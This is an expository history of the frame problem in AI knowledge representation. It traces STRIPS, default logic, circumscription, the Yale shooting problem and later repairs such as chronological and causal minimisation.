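Under Sandewall's rule, if x has property p in one situation, x still has it in the next unless the program can prove that p ends. This rule replaces a great many frame axioms, and users can cancel its conclusions by adding facts about what ends. But "unless" refers to what the program can prove, which depends in turn on its "unless" rules. Suppose one rule is that a missing book is on the shelf unless it is on the desk, and another is that it is on the desk unless it is on the shelf. The program will conclude that the book is on the shelf if it starts with the first rule, and on the desk if it starts with the second. Sandewall's "unless" operator had no definition in terms of models that would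 settle which conclusion follows.

### What the lists can miss

A delete list is correct only if its designer has foreseen every effect of the action. The operator for pushing a box, for example, produces a false description if a cup is standing on the box, much as the frames of 1969 did with the monkey. After a push from m to n, the new description has the box at n and the cup still at m. Nothing marks the formula for the cup's position as false, because it looks like any other formula that was correctly kept.

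Designers also have trouble with facts that follow from other facts. In the example with A, B, C and D, a program might store above(A, C) to avoid proving it again. When A moves to D, this formula becomes false, but the operator mentions only the block that moves, the block it leaves and the block it goes to, and C is none of these. In a taller tower, more formulas would be out of date.

Fikes and Nilsson handled derived facts by calling some predicates primitive and requiring operators to state changes only in those. Each derived formula carried a record of the primitive formulas that supported it. In their example, the fact that two boxes are next to each other depends on the position of each box. If an action deleted either position, STRIPS would no longer use the derived fact. In the blocks world, above(A, C) would be supported by on(A, B) and on(B, C), so STRIPS would stop using it once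 A was moved off B. If the move put A above D, the program would still have to derive that new fact.

The 1970 design also deliberately deleted more than it needed to. It removed any formula that mentioned a fact of the kind on the delete list, because Nilsson and Fikes wanted the new description to be consistent if the old one was. Taken literally, their rule would also remove the general law that an object in one place is not in another, since pushing a box deletes a fact about position. That law is still true after the push, so the program has no reason to delete it.

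STRIPS also limits what a user can ask. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, pointed out that STRIPS deals with one situation at a time and cannot reason about actions directly, because its operators are not part of the world it describes. In the situation calculus, a user can write ∀a colour(A, Red, result(a, S0)), which means that A will be red whatever anyone does next, and ask for a proof, but a STRIPS description has no formula for this.

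### When is the editing sound?

In 1985, Vladimir Lifschitz noticed that a working STRIPS system can go wrong if someone adds a true sentence to its database. McCarthy reported this and called it a defect of any system that updates its database by means other than deduction. For example, a user might add the true sentence "no block is on D" to the starting description above. The operator for moving a block doesn't delete this sentence, so after A moves to D, the description contains both it and on(A, D). The two contradict each other, so the prover can prove anything.

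Lifschitz published conditions in 1987 under which this cannot happen. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a version of his theorem that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked, restricts descriptions to atomic facts such as on(A, B), which excludes sentences like "no block is on D". The starting description must be true, and every operator must be sound. An operator is sound if, whenever its preconditions are true, someone can carry out the action and the following then holds:

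- Every fact on the add list is true.
- Every fact on the delete list is false, unless it is also on the add list.
- Every true fact that is not on the delete list is still true.
- Every false fact that is not on the add list is still false.

The theorem is that any plan the system accepts can then be carried out, and that the final description will be true. The proof goes through the plan one action at a time. If a description is true and the next operator is sound, the resulting description is also true.

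The last two conditions replace all the frame axioms, so the user does not have to write any, but the designer still has to be right that the action changes nothing outside the lists. The operator for pushing a box with a cup on it is unsound by this definition because its lists omit the cup's movement, and the designer can discover this only by considering what happens to the cup. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and credited Lifschitz with a satisfactory account of what it meant. They added that STRIPS had assumed that actions happen one at a time and take no time, and that nothing changes except through the plan.

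Add and delete lists are nevertheless still used. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a current language for writing planning problems. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* represents PDDL's basic actions as preconditions with an add list and a delete list. TU Wien's 2024 lecture slides, *Einführung in Artificial Intelligence*, still teach STRIPS, but in a version where any fact a description does not mention counts as false, whereas the 1971 program could leave such a fact undecided.

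*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* also contains a proof that every well-formed PDDL action of the add-and-delete kind is sound. The proof works because it defines an action as changing the facts on its lists and nothing else. A PDDL operator that leaves out the cup is therefore sound for an imaginary world in which cups stay behind when boxes move. The proof does not address whether the operator is also sound for the robot's room, which depends on the room itself.

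## How can a logic assume that things stay the same unless told otherwise?

STRIPS left a formula on its list on the assumption that nothing had changed the fact in question. Under this assumption, which logicians call the law of inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless there is evidence that something changes it. No sentence in STRIPS stated the law, which was built into the way the program edited its list. In the late 1970s several researchers tried to express the law in logic, where a program could combine it with the rest of its knowledge. To do so they had to go beyond classical logic.

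### What classical logic cannot express

In classical logic, a sentence that follows from some premises also follows from any larger set that includes those premises. Hayes called this the extension property in his 1973 survey, and logicians now call it monotonicity. McCarthy explained why it holds in *Circumscription* (1980). A proof from the smaller set is also a proof from the larger one, since it can ignore the extra premises. Similarly, every model of the larger set is also a model of the smaller one, so a sentence true in all models of the smaller set is true in all models of the larger.

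A program told only that someone moved a red block should conclude that the block is still red, but it should withdraw that conclusion if it is then told that the block went into a pot of blue paint. No set of classical axioms allows both the conclusion and its withdrawal.

A user could list the exceptions in the frame axiom, so that a moved block keeps its colour unless it is dropped in paint, varnish leaks onto it, and so on. The program would then have to prove that none of the listed accidents had happened, and the axiom would still be false if the user had forgotten one. Writing "unless something changes its colour" would cover every accident, but the program would then have to prove that nothing changes the colour, which it does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats monotonicity as the main obstacle to formalising the law of inertia, which has an open-ended set of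 exceptions.

Marvin Minsky criticized the whole logical approach for its monotonicity in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), which introduced his own kind of frames. He complained that each new axiom only permits more conclusions, and that a user has no direct way to add information about which conclusions the system should not draw. His frames, by contrast, could include information about what to do if an expectation turned out wrong.

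McCarthy accepted that common sense is not monotonic, but he wanted to extend logic rather than abandon it. He and others began to study nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. The "normally" operator of 1969 was an early sketch of such reasoning. In 1980, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published three much more precise proposals in a single issue.

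### Reiter's default rules

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, kept the language of classical logic and added new rules of inference. His rule about birds is

bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)

The M means "it is consistent to assume that". If x is a bird and it is consistent to assume that x flies, the program may infer that x flies. In general, a default rule has a prerequisite before the colon, a justification after the M and a conclusion after the stroke. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) regarded such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

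The assumption has to be consistent with both the stated facts and the conclusions of other default rules, which may contradict it. But those conclusions also depend on what is consistent, so the requirement is circular. Sandewall's "unless" operator already had this problem in 1972.

Reiter dealt with the circularity by defining an extension, a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably hold given the facts and the defaults. (This is unrelated to Hayes's extension property.) To find an extension, we first guess a set of sentences E. We then start from the facts alone, draw all their logical consequences, and apply every default whose prerequisite we have derived and whose justification is consistent with E. We repeat this until there is nothing more to add. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

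Reiter's definition gives two extensions for Sandewall's missing book, one with the book on the shelf and one with it on the desk. The program may adopt either, but the definition makes clear that doing so is a choice.

Some sets of defaults have no extension. With no other facts, the rule "if it is consistent to assume p, infer not-p" has none. If the guess E leaves out not-p, the rule applies and adds it. If E includes not-p, the rule does not apply, and nothing else justifies including not-p. Reiter proved that an extension always exists when every default is normal, which means that its justification and its conclusion are the same sentence, as in the rule about birds.

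The law of inertia is also a normal default. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, had already included a "frame default for causal worlds" in a survey of default reasoning in 1978. If holds(f, s) means that fluent f holds in situation s, one can write the default as

holds(f, s) : M holds(f, result(a, s)) / holds(f, result(a, s))

If a fluent f holds in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that f still holds after action a, the program may infer that it does. This default rule covers every action and fluent. If someone moves a red block to the garden, the program can infer that the block is still red because nothing contradicts that assumption. The rule does not apply when someone moves the block into the pot of blue paint, because the facts imply that it comes out blue. The frame axiom F1 led to a contradiction in that case.

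Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, whose paper appeared in the same issue, made M part of the language, so it could occur inside ordinary sentences. A user can then write "if it is consistent that a train is on the tracks, it is not safe to cross", and so conclude that crossing is unsafe without concluding that a train is there.

### Missionaries, cannibals and a missing bridge

McCarthy's own proposal was circumscription, a method of assuming that a predicate is true of as few things as the stated facts allow. He introduced it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, had represented each stage of the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The solver has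 to get from 331 to 000, and can do so in eleven crossings.

McCarthy asked what justifies replacing the story with these numbers. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle has no bridge, the solver replies that nobody said there wasn't one. If the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If the puzzle-setter gives him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it. Classical logic allows these proposals and objections because the puzzle has models with bridges and sea monsters.

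Some people had suggested to McCarthy that the program should treat a bridge as improbable. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He wanted a way to get from the stated facts to the normal case.

McCarthy's remedy was to write that a boat can carry people across a river unless something prevents it, and then to circumscribe "prevents". If the facts do not require that anything prevents the crossing, the program conjectures that nothing does. If the user later mentions a leak, the conjecture no longer holds. The language must therefore be able to refer to a leak or a lack of oars as a thing, which McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike. He pointed out that people already speak of "something wrong with the boat".

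### The circumscription formula

Let Facts(P) be all the stated facts, joined by "and", where P is the predicate that the program is to circumscribe. Let Facts(Q) be the same sentence with Q in place of P. Circumscribing P amounts to adopting the formula

Facts(P) ∧ ¬∃Q (Facts(Q) ∧ Q < P)

where Q < P means that everything that is Q is also P, but something is P without being Q. The formula therefore means that the facts are true of P, and are not true of any predicate that is strictly smaller than P.

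In one of McCarthy's examples, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let Q be the predicate "is identical to A, B or C". The facts are true of Q, since A, B and C all satisfy it, and everything that satisfies Q is a block. If there were another block, Q would be strictly smaller than "block", which the formula forbids. So A, B and C are the only blocks. If the user adds that D is a block, the facts are no longer true of Q, and the program can no longer draw this conclusion.

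Circumscription can also be described in terms of models. Suppose two models of the facts contain the same objects and agree on every predicate except P. If the things that are P in the first are only some of those that are P in the second, the first model is smaller. A model is minimal in P if no other model of the facts is smaller. McCarthy proved that whatever follows by circumscribing P is true in every model that is minimal in P. In classical logic, a conclusion must be true in every model of the premises, including those with a sea monster, but circumscription excludes models in which more things are P than necessary.

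There can be several minimal models. If A and B are different objects and the only other fact is that A is a block or B is a block, then A is the only block in some minimal models and B is the only block in others. The program can conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which one it is.

Circumscription sometimes allows more conclusions than a set of default rules does. McCarthy gave the example of a default rule that one block is not on another unless someone has stated that it is. With this rule, a program can infer that each block it can name is not on block A, but it would need a separate default to infer that there is no block on A. If the program circumscribes "on" instead, it can infer that no block is on A.

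### Whether Tweety can fly

In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Minsky repeated his claim that logic does not suit common sense and extended it to nonmonotonic logics. He challenged logicians to express what people know about which birds can fly. McCarthy drafted a reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), and gave a fuller answer in a conference paper, *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984).

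He used a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". Everything is abnormal in some way, and a bird that cannot fly may still have feathers, so he applied ab to aspects of things and not to the things themselves. A shortened version of his axioms, with the aspects renumbered, is:

- K1. bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → flies(x)
- K2. penguin(x) → bird(x)
- K3. penguin(x) → ab(aspect1(x))
- K4. penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → ¬flies(x)
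- K5. bird(Tweety)

K1 means that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 1. Penguins are abnormal in that aspect (K3), and they do not fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2 (K4), which allows for exceptions such as a penguin with a jetpack.

The program now circumscribes ab. The 1980 version of circumscription would not help here, because it could compare only models that agree on all the other predicates. If Tweety does not fly in one model, he does not fly in any model compared with it, and by K1 he is abnormal in aspect 1 in all of them. McCarthy therefore changed the definition so that the user can name other predicates that may vary while the program minimises ab. In this example, they are "flies" and "penguin".

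With that freedom, the facts do not require anything to be abnormal. So ab is true of nothing in the minimal models, and by K1 Tweety flies. If the user adds penguin(Tweety), K3 makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 1, so K1 no longer applies to him. Nothing makes him abnormal in aspect 2, so K4 implies that he does not fly. The user has cancelled the earlier conclusion by adding a fact, without changing any axiom.

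K3 is necessary even though K4 already covers penguins. Without K3, there would be two ways to minimise ab once Tweety is a penguin. He could be abnormal in aspect 1 and unable to fly, or abnormal in aspect 2 and able to fly. Neither model has less abnormality than the other, so the program could not determine whether he can fly. McCarthy called axioms like K3 "cancellation of inheritance" axioms, because they cancel what penguins would otherwise inherit from birds.

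The program also concludes, before anyone mentions penguins, that none exist, because a penguin would be an unnecessary abnormality. McCarthy acknowledged this unwanted result for ostriches. The user can avoid it by not letting "penguin" vary, but must then state that Tweety is not a penguin before the program can conclude that he flies. McCarthy proposed storing such choices in a separate "policy" database, but called the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

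McCarthy pointed out that a default such as "birds fly" can be a convention about what people have to mention, rather than a claim that most birds fly. If he hires someone to build a cage for his bird and the builder leaves off the top, he can refuse to pay even though he never said that the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin, he should have mentioned it.

### Inertia as an axiom

McCarthy had been trying to apply the method to actions since his note *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem* (1978). He wanted to start from a rule about where a block is after someone moves it, and use circumscription to conclude that the other blocks stay where they are. In his notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (early 1980), he contrasted this with STRIPS. With circumscription, nothing changes except what the program can show to change, whereas STRIPS relies on the user to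 list what changes.

The notes also give an example of why lists may be too crude. If Pat has gone from Palo Alto to Boston, whether his wife, car and clothes went with him depends on whether he has moved house or is on a trip. McCarthy doubted that common sense provides the clear division between primary and derived facts that STRIPS relied on.

The 1984 paper contains axioms for a world in which people can move and paint blocks. Location and colour are functions here, so that colour(A, S0) = Red means that A is red in S0. The main axioms amount to these:

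- L1. ¬ab(aspect1(x, a, s)) → location(x, result(a, s)) = location(x, s)
- L2. ¬ab(aspect2(x, a, s)) → colour(x, result(a, s)) = colour(x, s)
- L3. ab(aspect1(x, move(x, p), s))
- L4. ¬ab(aspect3(x, p, s)) → location(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = p

L1 and L2 state the law of inertia for locations and colours. L3 makes an exception to L1 for a block that someone moves, and by L4 the block then arrives at p unless something is abnormal about the move. Painting has a similar pair of axioms.

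Suppose block A is red, block B is green, and both are in the house. Someone then moves A to the garden. The program minimises ab and lets locations and colours vary, instead of using frame axioms. It also needs the assumption that different names stand for different things, which McCarthy treated as a separate problem.

The facts require only one abnormality for this action, the one L3 requires for A's location. Hence A arrives in the garden (L4) and is still red (L2), while B is still green (L2) and in the house (L1). L1 to L4 also have models in which B turns blue when A moves. But in those models ab must also be true of B's colour, and there is a smaller model that differs only in that B stays green and nothing about B is abnormal. The models in which B turns blue are therefore not minimal, and the program ignores them.

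L3 serves the same purpose as K3 in the penguin example. Without it, the program could minimise ab either by assuming that A moved normally, which would be an exception to inertia, or by assuming that A stayed in the house, which would be an exception to L4. Both exceptions count equally as abnormalities, so McCarthy wrote L3 to make the program conclude that A moved.

Exceptions are now easy to add. If the user states that anything put into the pot of blue paint comes out blue, L2 implies that something is abnormal about the colour of a red block moved there. There is no contradiction, and L2 still applies to all other moves. McCarthy dealt with failed actions in the same way. One further axiom makes a move abnormal in aspect 3 if the block is too heavy, or if something is on top of it or in its destination. He also specified that specks of dust do not count as being in the way.

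One can replace L1 and L2 with a single law for all fluents:

¬ab(f, a, s) → (holds(f, result(a, s)) ↔ holds(f, s))

If fluent f is not abnormal with respect to action a in situation s, then f holds after the action if and only if it held before. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, called a law of this kind the "common-sense law of inertia". He wrote out only the half that keeps a true fluent true. The other half keeps a false fluent false, so that a closed door does not open when someone paints a block.

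For the household robot, this one law replaces at least 960 frame axioms. The user still has to write the effect axioms and state, for each effect, that the affected fluent is an exception to inertia. To add another action, the user only has to describe what it changes.

### What it costs to compute

The user writes less, but the program may have to do more work. In classical first-order logic, where "every" and "some" apply only to objects, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may go on forever if there is none. To apply one of Reiter's defaults, a program has to establish that there is no proof of the contrary, and no general procedure can always do this. McCarthy observed in 1984 that such a program would have to show that its sentences have a model, perhaps by constructing one, and he knew of no program that did so.

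With circumscription, the program adds one formula to the facts and then reasons by deduction, so it needs no separate test for consistency. But the formula contains "there is no predicate Q", so it belongs to second-order logic, where "every" and "some" also apply to predicates. No mechanical procedure can prove everything that follows in second-order logic. In practice, someone has to think of the right predicate to put in place of Q. In the bird example, McCarthy chose the predicates himself, by what he called wishful thinking about which creatures ought to fly, and checked the proof with EKL, Jussi Ketonen's interactive theorem prover.

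Sometimes the formula is equivalent to one in first-order logic, which removes the difficulty. Vladimir Lifschitz proved in 1984 that this holds for a certain class of axioms without functions. The situation calculus is outside that class because its function *result* produces new situations endlessly. McCarthy had shown in 1980 that circumscribing "number" in two axioms, that 0 is a number and that the successor of a number is a number, gives the principle of mathematical induction, which is not equivalent to any single first-order formula.

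Circumscription also does not remove the burden that Green found in 1969. A program that reasons one step at a time must still derive each fact it needs again after every action, and it must now also establish each time that the fluent is not an exception to inertia.

McCarthy had found a more awkward case shortly before the conference. He added an axiom that canaries fly unless they are abnormal in an aspect specific to canaries, and stated that Tweety is a canary. When he minimised ab and let all the other predicates vary, he could no longer conclude that Tweety flies. Tweety could be an exception to the rule that things in general do not fly, or to the rule that canaries do, and each counts as one abnormality. McCarthy proposed giving some abnormalities priority over others but had no general method for assigning the priorities.

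He nevertheless claimed in the 1984 paper that its axioms solve the frame problem for a world of blocks that people can move and paint, and the abstract of the version published in 1986 still lists the frame problem among its applications. A user could now describe each action by its effects, state once that everything else stays the same, and add exceptions later without rewriting anything. By then Lifschitz had found that simple versions of the law allow unintended models, and in 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example with only three actions in which the law fails to give the obvious answer.

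## Why did minimising change give the wrong answer in the Yale shooting problem?

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, computer scientists at Yale University, wanted to find out whether the new logics gave the conclusions their users intended. Hanks and McDermott (1986) observed in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* that logicians had mostly studied the logics' technical properties, while people working on stories or conversation had used default rules informally and hoped the logic would support them. The law of inertia made a good test because researchers had long assumed that nonmonotonic logic could handle it. The paper's example is called the Yale shooting problem. The paper won a prize at that year's AAAI conference, and a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, followed in 1987.

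### Load, wait, shoot

A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots him. Hanks and McDermott's axioms amount to these:

- Y1. holds(Alive, S0)
- Y2. holds(Loaded, result(load, s))
- Y3. holds(Loaded, s) → ab(Alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(Dead, result(shoot, s))
- Y4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

Y3 means if the gun is loaded, Fred is dead after the shot, which is an exception to the rule that he stays alive. Y4 is the half of the law of inertia that keeps a true fluent true. No axiom mentions waiting, because Hanks and McDermott intended nothing to change during the wait.

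Let S1, S2 and S3 be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Without circumscription, the program can prove that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but nothing about S2 or S3. So it minimises ab, which is supposed to let it conclude that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that Fred dies.

The axioms do have a minimal model in which this happens, but they have another in which the gun unloads itself while everyone is waiting:

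| | S1 (after loading) | S2 (after waiting) | S3 (after shooting) | Only exception to inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | ab(Alive, shoot, S2) |
| Rival model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | ab(Loaded, wait, S1) |

(The gun is still loaded after the shot in the intended model because no axiom states that shooting empties it.)

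Every model contains at least one of the two exceptions. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, Y3 makes the shot an exception to Fred's staying alive. If it is not, Y4 makes the wait an exception to the gun's staying loaded. For the three actions in the story, each of the two models has exactly one exception. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so both models are minimal and circumscription does not rule out either.

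In McCarthy's blocks world, B could stay green without anything else becoming abnormal, but here the gun can stay loaded only if Fred becomes abnormal instead. The program can conclude only what is true in both models, so it cannot conclude whether Fred is alive or dead in S3.

Hanks and McDermott described how someone might arrive at each model. Someone who starts at S0 and assumes at each step that nothing is abnormal unless it has to be will keep the gun loaded through the wait, and must then conclude that Fred dies. Someone who works backwards from S3 first assumes that the shot is not an exception. Y3 then implies that the gun was not loaded in S2, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

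Having two minimal models is not always a fault. Hanks and McDermott gave the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the program can't determine whether Nixon was a pacifist, and they found it hard to imagine how a logic could do better. But in that example the user has written two rules that conflict. The shooting example has a single rule, that things are normal, and people have no doubt about the answer. The conflict arises because assuming that one thing is normal allows the program to deduce that another is not.

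### The argument about logic

Hanks and McDermott then replaced circumscription with one of Reiter's default rules:

: M ¬ab(f, a, s) / ¬ab(f, a, s)

This rule lets the program assume that anything is normal if that is consistent. The resulting theory has two extensions, which match the two minimal models. They found the same pair of outcomes in McDermott and Doyle's logic, and with a different representation of time. The fault therefore did not lie in circumscription alone, or in the situation calculus.

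Hanks and McDermott also observed that the intended model differs from the others in that its exceptions come as late as possible. None of the three logics, as published, could express a preference for such a model. A logician could devise a more elaborate version of circumscription that did, but they thought this would add little, because the user would first have to know which models were right and then look for an axiom that selected them. They considered the preference itself the real theory of the reasoning, and thought circumscription axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations". Hanks had already written a program that got the right answer by working out how long each fact lasts, starting with the earliest. In an earlier report, they argued that if a procedure of this kind was the best available description of the reasoning, logic became less attractive as a language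 for AI.

McCarthy read that report in January 1986 and wrote to them. In his message, included in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), he agreed that the report raised important problems but was surprised at "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" on so little evidence. He thought all three logics might still handle the example if someone revised the axioms, perhaps by treating causes as things the axioms can refer to. To show that logic could not do the job, one would have to find a general property that the reasoning needs and every logic lacks. Researchers had done this once before, when they realised that common sense is not monotonic.

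McDermott went further the next year in *A critique of pure reason* (1987), which criticised logicism, the programme of writing down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. McCarthy had begun this programme, and Hayes had proposed in 1978 to pursue it on a much larger scale. McDermott was criticising the field from inside, since he had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. In ETAI's *Colloquium Actions and Change*, an online debate among researchers, Hayes wrote that he had "never been very impressed" by the shooting problem because it did not seem to him to be a problem. Murray Shanahan, a logician who worked on the frame problem, replied that one should separate the story about the gun from the difficulty, which arises only under certain approaches to the frame problem. This distinction favours McCarthy's side of the argument. Hanks and McDermott had shown for three logics that minimising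 exceptions one situation at a time gives the wrong models, but other axioms and other things to minimise were still untried.

### Preferring later changes

One repair was to build the preference for late exceptions into the logic. Lifschitz had suggested this before the Yale report appeared, in a September 1985 abstract, *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem*. He noted that McCarthy's law "doesn't quite work" in a blocks world with stacking, because minimising exceptions in one situation can conflict with minimising them in another, and he proposed giving priority to avoiding the earlier ones. Over the following months he worked out pointwise circumscription, which minimises a predicate one case at a time, in an order the user specifies. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, called the preferred models "chronologically minimal" and designed a new logic around them.

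Henry Kautz, at the University of Rochester, gave a simple definition of the preference in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986). He numbered the instants of time and recorded a change whenever a fluent stopped being true. One model is at least as good as another if, for every change in the first, the second has either the same change or an earlier one that the first lacks. In effect, the program finds the first instant at which the two models' changes differ, prefers the model with fewer changes at that instant, and ignores everything that happens afterwards.

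In Kautz's version of the story, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded at time 1, and someone fires at time 3. Firing a loaded gun kills Fred and empties the gun, so the intended model has two changes, both at time 4. In the rival model, the gun unloads itself at time 2 or 3, and nothing else changes. A program that only counted changes would choose the rival. Under Kautz's definition, the intended model, in which Fred dies, is better because nothing has changed in it yet when the gun unloads itself in the rival.

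Kautz ended his paper with a case in which his own method fails. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning, and at time 1000 he learns that it is gone. His method prefers models in which changes happen as late as possible, so it implies that the car disappeared just before he found out, even though a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked. Ordinary circumscription does better here. Every model in which the car disappears once is minimal, whatever the time, so circumscription implies only that the car disappeared at some point.

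The same thing happens in a story that Andrew Baker and Matthew Ginsberg called the "murder mystery" in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989). Fred is alive, someone shoots at him and then waits, and at the end he is dead. Nobody has said whether the gun was loaded. People infer that it was and that the shot killed him. A program that assumes changes happen as late as possible infers that Fred survived the shot and died without cause during the wait. Baker and Ginsberg considered reversing this assumption for such stories, so that changes happen as early as possible. Fred would then die when the gun is fired, but the program still couldn't infer that the gun was loaded, because an exception to inertia can occur without any stated cause.

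Time order works when the program reasons forwards from a known start, because causes come before their effects. It is not enough when the program has to reason backwards to explain an observation at the end. Kautz concluded that persistence requires "a richer theory of causation".

### Minimising causes instead of changes

McCarthy's suggestion about causes led to a different repair. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action*, and Haugh (1987), in *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection*, had the program minimise causal connections. In the notation that Baker and Ginsberg used to explain the idea, the user states the effects of the actions like this:

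- C1. causes(load, Loaded, True)
- C2. causes(shoot, Alive, False)

The user adds that shooting has this effect only if the gun is loaded, and that no fluent changes unless an action causes it to. The program then assumes there are no causal connections beyond those the user's statements require.

The gun now stays loaded. For it to become unloaded during the wait, waiting would have to cause that, so the rival model needs a third connection, causes(wait, Loaded, False). It also keeps the other two, because C1 and C2 are true whether or not anyone fires a loaded gun. In Hanks and McDermott's version, the gun's unloading added one exception to the list, but Fred's survival removed another. Here, Fred's survival removes nothing, because causes has no situation argument. The rival model therefore has both of the intended model's connections plus a third, so only the intended model is minimal.

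The program also solves the murder mystery correctly. C2 explains Fred's death if the gun was loaded, but otherwise the program has to add a new connection. So it infers that the gun was loaded.

Indirect effects cause trouble, however. Baker and Ginsberg added the fluent Dead, with the axiom that Fred is dead if and only if he is not alive. (Hanks and McDermott had used both fluents without connecting them, so their axioms did not imply that a dead Fred is not alive.) If Dead becomes true when someone shoots Fred, something must cause that too, and the program should conclude that shooting does. But the list of connections can also be minimal if loading the gun kills Fred. The gun is unloaded at the start, so it is never loaded while Fred is alive. He is therefore already dead whenever anyone fires a loaded gun, and the list needs connections between loading and Fred's death instead of the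 one between shooting and Dead. Neither list contains the other, so minimisation allows both.

The user could prevent this by stating that shooting causes Fred to be dead. Baker and Ginsberg replied that it is generally impossible to list every causal connection, because some follow from other facts about how the world is arranged. They knew of several proposals for avoiding the problem but found none completely satisfactory. Hanks and McDermott had a different objection. They thought people had introduced nonmonotonic logic so that users could write rules like the law of inertia in an intuitive form, and the causal axioms did not seem intuitive to them.

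Kautz's car example also remains awkward. Suppose the only two actions between parking the car and finding it gone are waits, and waiting has no preconditions. The program has to conclude that waiting makes the car disappear, and therefore that the car disappeared during the first wait. This is as arbitrary as saying that it disappeared at the last moment. To do better, the program has to be able to assume that an unreported action occurred.

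### Comparing all possible situations

Baker found a way to keep the law of inertia and still minimise exceptions to it, which he published at a conference in 1989 and revised as *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* (1991). He added an axiom stating that every consistent combination of fluents holds in some situation. He also had the program keep the facts about each situation fixed when comparing models and let the function *result* vary, so the models may differ in which situation an action leads to.

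Suppose there are four situations, one for each combination of Fred being alive or not and the gun being loaded or not. In one of them, Q, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Q exists whatever happens in the story, and shooting in Q kills Fred, so ab(Alive, shoot, Q) is true in every model. Loading the gun brings the story to Q. If waiting then leads back to Q, nothing changes and no exception is needed. If waiting leads to the situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is not loaded, ab(Loaded, wait, Q) must also be true.

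Nothing offsets this extra exception in the second model. In Hanks and McDermott's version, unloading the gun removed an exception, because a shot at that point in the story was no longer fatal. Here the shot in Q is fatal even if nobody in the story fires it, so that exception remains. The intended model therefore has strictly fewer exceptions, and Fred dies.

Baker's method conflicts with the usual assumption in logic that different names stand for different things, because *result* can vary in the way the method requires only if result(wait, Q) and Q may turn out to be the same situation. Baker and Ginsberg noted this conflict and said it made the idea difficult to implement. In their joint paper they therefore distinguished a situation, which has a history of actions, from a state, which is only a list of fluent values. Abnormality depends on the state, so two situations in which Fred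 is alive and the gun is loaded count as one for this purpose, however they came about, and *result* no longer has to vary. The user has to specify which fluents make up a complete state, which Baker and Ginsberg admitted was fairly restrictive.

Their version also solves the murder mystery and, at least in small examples, handles the indirect effects that the causal theories could not. In their blocks world, an axiom states that a block can be in only one place at a time, so when someone moves a block, the program can infer that it has left its old place without being told. The axiom that every state exists conflicts with such constraints, since no situation has two blocks in the same place. Baker and Ginsberg therefore had the program assume that as few states as possible are inconsistent before considering any exceptions to inertia.

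If a car is missing after two waits, their axioms imply only that it disappeared during one of them, since an exception permits a change without requiring one. This is the answer most people would give. But the exception applies to every situation in the same state, so the program can no longer conclude that a car parked there again would still be there after another wait.

### The frame default reconsidered

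In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), Lifschitz pointed out that Hanks and McDermott had never tested the frame default, the rule Reiter proposed for the frame problem, which lets a program assume directly that a fluent keeps its value. They had used a default about the predicate ab instead, following McCarthy. Nobody had yet used Reiter's rule to describe a particular domain. Hanks and McDermott's argument did not show that the rule fails, but after it appeared most people doubted that default logic could solve the frame problem at all.

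Whether the frame default passes the test depends on how the user writes the effect of shooting. If the user writes an ordinary implication, that if the gun is loaded then Fred is not alive after the shot, the program can assume by inertia that Fred is alive in S3 and infer that the gun was not loaded in S2. This prevents it from assuming that the gun stayed loaded, so the unwanted extension returns. If the user instead writes the effect as a rule of inference, the program can go from "the gun is loaded" to "Fred is not alive after the shot" but cannot use the rule to reason backwards. Nothing then prevents it from assuming that the gun stays loaded, so the rule applies and Fred dies in the theory's only extension.

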